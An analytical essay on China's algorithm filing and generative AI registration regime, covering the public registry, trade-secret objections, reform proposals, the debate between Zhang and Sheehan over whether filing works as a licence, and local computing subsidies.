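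DeepSeek's filing shows what an outsider can learn from the registry. The company's first entry appeared in the June 2024 batch, before it released the model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Someone reading the lists closely could have learned that DeepSeek had an algorithm on file, which product used it and what the company said it was for.

A reader of DeepSeek's entry could not have learned how large the model was, what data DeepSeek had used, what the training cost or how well the model performed. Nothing in the entry would have made DeepSeek stand out from more than 940 earlier filings. The entry almost certainly described an earlier model than the one that made the company famous, and people had to use that earlier model or read DeepSeek's own technical reports to judge it. Counting entries would also have been misleading, because DeepSeek still had only two in November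 2025, while Xiaobing had 14.

The lists are therefore more useful for checking a particular company than for discovering important ones. They also help track broad changes, such as the shift from recommendation to generative AI. The CAC's separate lists of generative AI filings and registrations serve the same purpose for a narrower group of services.

### Trade secrets and Chinese proposals for reform

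The main objection to publishing more is that an algorithm may be a company's most valuable asset. According to Wan and Peng, Chinese courts began to protect algorithms as trade secrets with a Shenzhen case. Liu expects most companies to hold back their core technology even where disclosure is compulsory, which would leave the filing superficial. Publishing more may also mean that the regulator learns less, because a company that fears publication has a reason to withhold information from it. The 2022 rules are meant to prevent this by requiring officials to keep trade secrets confidential.

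Few of these scholars ask for complete openness. Cui Dong and Xia Yupei (2024), in *算法透明的困境及规制路径研究*, consider it neither realistic nor reasonable. They prefer limited transparency suited to the setting, with a stronger filing system as one of the means. An would make the filing procedure strict, with penalties for not filing, but let companies decide which technical details to provide based on the kind of model they use. An gives the example of k-means, a method that sorts data into a number of groups chosen in advance. A company may have no detailed reasoning to file for why it chose that number. The weakness of this approach is that companies can file little of substance, as the optional fields on the form already allow.

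Liu criticizes the form for asking for much the same superficial information whatever the risk. Pi and colleagues' seven templates show that the CAC does distinguish between types of algorithm, but algorithms of the same type can pose different risks. A feed for a small recipe app and one for a national news app could use the same template. Liu proposes more disclosure for riskier algorithms, a list of matters that companies need not publish, and a channel for the public to report problems.

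Another of Liu's proposals would undo much of this by letting companies use algorithms they had developed themselves without disclosing or filing them, as long as the algorithms were explainable. Since large platforms usually develop their own recommendation systems, the proposal could exempt many of the algorithms that people most want to know about.

The article from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China focuses on the authorities' role. It recommends clearer duties to receive and review filings, different review standards for different classes of algorithm, and random inspections with published results. It also proposes that agencies share filing information and supervise companies according to their compliance records. A market regulator investigating prices could then use what a platform has told the CAC. Such sharing would give the state more information, but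 not necessarily the public.

An offers the best argument for going further. After the media reported that Meituan's delivery algorithm was squeezing its couriers, the company disclosed and changed how it estimated delivery times. An thinks Meituan would have been hard to hold legally liable, so publicity achieved what the law probably could not. But the pressure came from journalists, not from a filing. Couriers may now get more information by another route. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 27)* (2026) reported that guidelines from the party and the State Council, China's cabinet, call for workers to have a right to know about algorithm rules and help set them, and for platforms to consult unions on pay and delivery times.

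Wan and Peng suggest a standard disclosure template, modelled partly on Britain's, that would cover an algorithm's purpose and some technical information but not its source code. They also recommend telling people what difference in their circumstances would have changed a decision. For instance, a lender could tell a rejected applicant that a higher income would have led to approval, without revealing the whole formula.

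Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold code, model weights and perhaps detailed lists of training data, but not to make the public search through Word files. The CAC could put the fields it already publishes into a searchable database without revealing anything new about a company. It could also publish how many filings officials return and the most common reasons. The public would learn more about the review from that than from another list of approved names.

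## The case that the system serves industrial policy, and whether it is a licence

Knowing how many filings officials return would also help settle whether the system helps or hinders Chinese AI companies. In a 2024 draft article, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Huyue Zhang argues in detail that it helps. She writes about Chinese AI law in general, mainly the Interim Measures, but the filing matters to her argument because it is the main hurdle between an AI company and the Chinese public. If that hurdle is high, the law can hardly be as friendly to industry as she says.

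### How a restrictive law can help an industry

Zhang starts from the legal scholar Richard McAdams's idea that laws change behaviour partly through what they express. People learn from a law what the authorities want and what others are likely to do, and they adjust even if nobody punishes them. She thinks this effect is especially strong in China, where officials and judges answer to their superiors and watch closely for changes in policy.

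Companies can therefore learn a good deal from changes between a draft and the final law. Zhang gives the example of a 2015 draft of the Foreign Investment Law, which proposed stricter controls on the offshore structures that Chinese technology companies use to raise money abroad. The final law of 2019 left out these controls, and many investors took the omission as a sign that the government would tolerate the structures.

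The Interim Measures changed in a similar way. The CAC's draft of April 2023 required training data and AI-generated content to be true and accurate, and gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced prohibited content. The final version called only for appropriate measures to improve accuracy and dropped the deadline. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies also signed the final text, including three that promote AI: the science ministry, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planner. Zhang concludes that the officials who wanted growth prevailed over those who wanted strict control.

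They had good reason to reassure investors. A crackdown between 2020 and 2022 had cut more than $1 trillion from the value of China's large technology companies, and the economy was weak. Zhang Linghan, the law professor who emphasises holding platforms to account, wrote that July that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to national security.

The Measures also coordinate AI regulation and development by directing each ministry to regulate AI within its own field, encouraging companies and universities to work together, and calling for shared training data and efficient use of computing power. A company that knows these priorities can follow them and expect support.

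Zhang then points to two exemptions. The Measures do not apply to services that companies don't offer to the public, and among public services only those that can sway public opinion need approval. She thinks these exemptions spare small start-ups in particular. In practice, officials interpret the public-opinion test broadly and have sometimes wanted filings for business products, so the exemption for research and internal use is probably the most reliable.

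Finally, she argues that the public gets little protection in return. The Measures largely repeat existing duties, such as those on privacy and copyright, and don't settle when training a model infringes copyright. When she wrote, she knew of no case in which a Chinese AI company had been held liable under these laws. She also cites a November 2023 ruling in which the Beijing Internet Court gave copyright to an image made with AI. The judge said that such protection would encourage people to use the technology. The ruling is weak evidence of leniency towards AI companies, since the dispute was between two individuals.

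Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, offers some support for the idea that industry influences the rules. In 2020 Tencent's research institute proposed the neutral term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfake" and urged governments not to regulate too quickly. The CAC adopted the term but defined it to cover far more than the face-swapping videos that had worried officials, so Tencent may have helped bring more products under the filing requirement. Sheehan also traces the first two sets of rules to the party's concern about online content, with other aims added later, which means industry could soften such rules without having been the reason for them.

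### The danger of acting too late

Zhang thinks this leniency is unwise. She argues that when the whole state is promoting a technology, officials may put off dealing with its dangers until the harm is obvious and hard to reverse. She sees the same pattern in China's handling of Covid-19, the 2021 energy crisis and the property market. The exemptions add to the risk, because an accident could begin in a laboratory or factory whose AI nobody had to file. In a 2023 commentary in the Taipei Times, she also warned that shielding large technology companies from accountability could entrench their dominance and eventually stifle innovation.

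Zhang's newer writing keeps her main idea. In *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom*, Zhang (2025) describes China's approach as business-friendly but volatile, and sees advantages in America's more decentralised system. *The Rise of the Chinese Platform State* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) discusses China's strategy of deploying AI cheaply and on a large scale.

Unpredictable approvals are a serious problem for companies that have to file. If officials can approve models quickly when they want growth, they can also slow approvals when they don't, without changing the law. A recent case outside the filing system shows how abruptly the state can act. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, recounts Meta's $2 billion agreement to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from Beijing to Singapore. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the parties to withdraw the deal,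 and its one-line statement cited only "laws and regulations".

### Zhang and Sheehan on the licence

China has a long tradition of filing systems that are not licences. According to Sheehan, the state keeps such records of construction projects, published books and the colours of cars, and usually asks only for basic information. He argues that the filing for generative AI began to work more like a licence in 2023, because regulators withheld their acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

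Zhang, by contrast, writes that since late 2023 many AI companies have only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, instead of obtaining a licence before launch. She bases this on interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong in December 2023.

In her article, Zhang also calls China the first and only country to require a licence for launching such services, and describes the first approved companies as having received licences. She and Sheehan therefore agree that the requirement began as a licence in practice, but disagree about whether it was still one by early 2024.

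The lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed that spring considered only the algorithm filing a formality, which supports Sheehan's view. The difference between the two procedures may also explain what Zhang heard. A lawyer whose client had completed only the algorithm filing could truthfully say that it was a matter of registering. Another might have been describing an early version of today's registration for applications that use somebody else's model. A local procedure can also be demanding, as the provincial testing in Guangdong shows.

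Officials don't need much technical skill to run a strict system of this kind. Sheehan cites a Wall Street Journal report of a meeting where CAC officials understood so little about algorithms that ByteDance's representatives resorted to metaphors. Such an official would struggle to find a flaw in a model's design, but could easily read a chatbot's answer about Xi Jinping and send the model back.

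### What the numbers can show

Zhang's best evidence that approval is easy to get is how quickly the first companies received it. On 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, 11 companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, received permission to launch. (Zhang gives the number as eight in her Taipei Times commentary.) But the CAC had published a draft of the measures in April, so officials and companies could have been discussing these models for months. Large companies are also a poor test of how hard approval is to get, since Zhang says they have the money and staff to comply.

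Approvals then rose quickly. Zhang counts more than 40 models and related applications by January 2024, and Bit Wise gives 190 by August. A system meant to keep most companies out probably wouldn't produce this growth, but the counts don't include how long each company waited or what it had to change.

The percentages are even less informative. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said in January 2024 that China had 238 large language models, of which about 40, or 17%, had approval. 36kr estimated that about 45% of 305 models had approval by May. The share probably rose because models that were waiting in January had received approval by May, not because officials became nearly three times as lenient in four months. The two sources may also have counted differently.

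If none of the 60 models from research institutions had been filed, leaving them out would raise the May figure to about 56%. That still would not be a pass rate, because some of the remaining models were probably for businesses only, and the owners of others may still have been revising them. A model that passed on its fifth attempt would also count the same as one that passed on its first.

The absence of published refusals doesn't support either side. Officials may accept almost everything, or they may keep asking for changes until a company complies or gives up. It would be far more useful to know how long acceptance takes and how many companies abandoned the process.

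Sun treats filing as a condition of survival and says the self-assessment for a generative AI service runs to more than 100 pages. His claim that the companies that have filed "are the only firms that exist" goes too far, because it overlooks those that sell only to businesses. Enforcement also appears to be selective. According to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026*, the CAC may take down unfiled public services in enforcement sweeps, particularly services with many users or services that generate illegal content. A small service might therefore operate unfiled for some time, but a company that hopes to reach millions of people can't count on doing so.

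Zhang acknowledges that the filing also burdens companies, and that domestic licensing is one reason many Chinese start-ups look for customers abroad. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may concentrate on business customers, or launch overseas while they wait for a result at home.

### Simpler for some companies

Bit Wise notes that in spring 2024 the CAC relaxed its security assessments for sending data abroad, partly because it couldn't keep up with the requests. Registration has since brought some AI companies similar relief. This process looks much like what Zhang described in 2024, but it is open only to apps that use an already filed model.

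Companies that offer the public a new model of their own still face testing, and the technical requirements have eased too little to suggest that the system is no longer a licence. The draft standard of October 2023, which Sheehan describes, would have required each training data set to contain less than 4% objectionable content. The final national standard sets the limit at 5% and keeps the pass mark for a model's answers at 90%.

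The lighter procedure may still serve industrial policy in a way that Zhang's article does not discuss. A start-up that wants to launch quickly has good reason to build on a model that has already completed the filing. Since nearly all such models are Chinese, this sends business to domestic rather than foreign developers. The effect would be the same whether the CAC intended it or only wanted to reduce its workload.

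### What kind of legal act is a filing?

Chinese legal scholars approach the same problem through administrative law. Wang Youhai explains that a licence, unlike a filing, starts from a general ban on an activity, which officials then lift for particular applicants.

Some filings nevertheless work as licences. In 2020 the market regulator in Hefei, a city in eastern China, issued a document requiring lift maintenance companies to file, and barred those that had not filed from maintaining lifts there. Wang Youhai considers such a filing a licence under another name. He wants the authorities to abolish these filings or make them real licences by law.

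Whether filing legally counts as a licence matters because licences come with legal safeguards. China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries create licences through their own rules. It also sets deadlines for decisions, requires officials to give reasons for a refusal and lets applicants challenge it. If regulators keep sending a company's chatbot back for further training, the company may never receive a refusal it can challenge. A disguised licence could therefore be harsher than an open one, even if every company eventually passes.

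Liu Tianlong sets out four views of the algorithm filing in Chinese scholarship:

- It is a licence, because a product cannot enter the market without it.
- It is an official confirmation, which gives the algorithm public standing.
- It is a notification, which officials must accept if the documents are in order.
- It is a factual act, meaning that officials collect and store information without changing anyone's legal rights.

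Liu defends the last view, arguing that officials check only the form of what companies submit. This fairly describes the original algorithm filing but not the generative AI filing, in which officials test the model. Liu's own proposals are also hard to reconcile with that view. They include strict review and firm approval before an algorithm goes into use, which would affect a company's rights. Liu would even require a separate "algorithm licence" for some uses of generative AI, such as making films.

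Wang Youhai rejects the idea that filing is a mere factual act, because it creates legal duties for both companies and officials. He regards it as an administrative act of its own kind that Chinese law has not yet properly defined. The classification affects companies' remedies, because a company has little to take to court if a filing changes nobody's rights. He argues that officials should explain why they reject a filing, that companies should be able to seek administrative review or sue, and that officials should be liable if they delay or invent extra conditions.

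His categories suggest different answers for the two procedures. The algorithm filing fits what he calls a notification filing, because it comes after launch and officials check it for completeness. The generative AI filing fits his definition of a disguised licence, because officials examine the substance before launch and a company that doesn't satisfy them can't lawfully go ahead.

Wang Youhai would also allow only laws and regulations, which rank above ministry rules, to create filing requirements. About three-fifths of the filing requirements that central government bodies administer come from ministry rules. The 2022 algorithm rules and the Interim Measures are both ministry rules, so even the easy algorithm filing would need a higher-ranking legal basis.

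A general AI law could provide it. In August 2023 DigiChina published a translation of a model law by experts at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, along with a forum discussing it. The model law proposes a negative list of AI products and services that would need a permit, while all others would need only a filing. This would make the licence explicit, but its burden would depend on the length of the list. A list limited to a few dangerous uses would free most chatbots from prior approval, but one covering every service able to sway opinion would largely put today's practice into law.

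A different group of scholars published a draft AI law in March 2024. Article 53, which Liu quotes, would require providers of "key" AI to file within seven working days of learning that officials had given them that status. The authorities would then have 30 working days to accept the filing or ask for more material. This draft stays closer to the 2022 rules but replaces the public-opinion test with official designation. Neither text is law, and Zhang thought in 2024 that a national AI law could still be years away.

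### Subsidies and competition between cities

Local subsidies are more obviously industrial policy than the filing is. Many are vouchers that cover part of a company's bill for computing power. According to Sun, Shenzhen distributed nearly 200 million yuan (about $28 million) to about 40 companies in March 2025. Hangzhou's programme is worth 250 million yuan a year, and the one in Yizhuang, a development zone in Beijing, is worth 100 million.

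Sun sees the filing and the subsidies as parts of one system, in which the state uses the filing to admit only companies that meet its standards and then rewards them with subsidies. He writes that every company in the voucher programmes has already completed the filing. This seems doubtful, because a start-up needs computing power to train its first model before it has anything to file.

A payment for each filing would tie the system to industrial policy much more closely. Shenzhen reportedly offers up to 1 million yuan per filed algorithm, but the report is unconfirmed, and Sun's account of the city's subsidies does not mention it. If confirmed, the payments would show that local officials want more filings, but not that the CAC designed the system to help industry, since a city can subsidise compliance with a rule it had no part in writing.

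The timing of the local measures suggests competition between cities more than a detailed national plan. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed laws to promote AI in 2022, before the Interim Measures. Hangzhou announced its support in 2024 and Shenzhen paid out its first vouchers in 2025, but according to Sun, one of the first national policy documents to mention compute vouchers appeared in January 2026. He describes Shenzhen's spending as an attempt to outdo Hangzhou and Beijing. Zhang cites research that found excessive competition between regional governments and little national coordination.

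The cities are still competing to meet goals the central government set, beginning with its national AI plan of 2017. Yizhuang refunds 40% of computing costs to companies that use Chinese chips and 30% to others, while Hangzhou refunds 30% and 20%. Both offer the same ten-percentage-point bonus for domestic chips, probably because they are responding to the same national priority or copying each other in pursuit of it.

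Ma (2024), in *Regulation in pursuit of artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty*, finds a similar division in the law, where central rules both restrict and support the industry while local rules support it. The filing requirement is one of the central rules, and the clearest help for industry comes from cities that do not control the filing.
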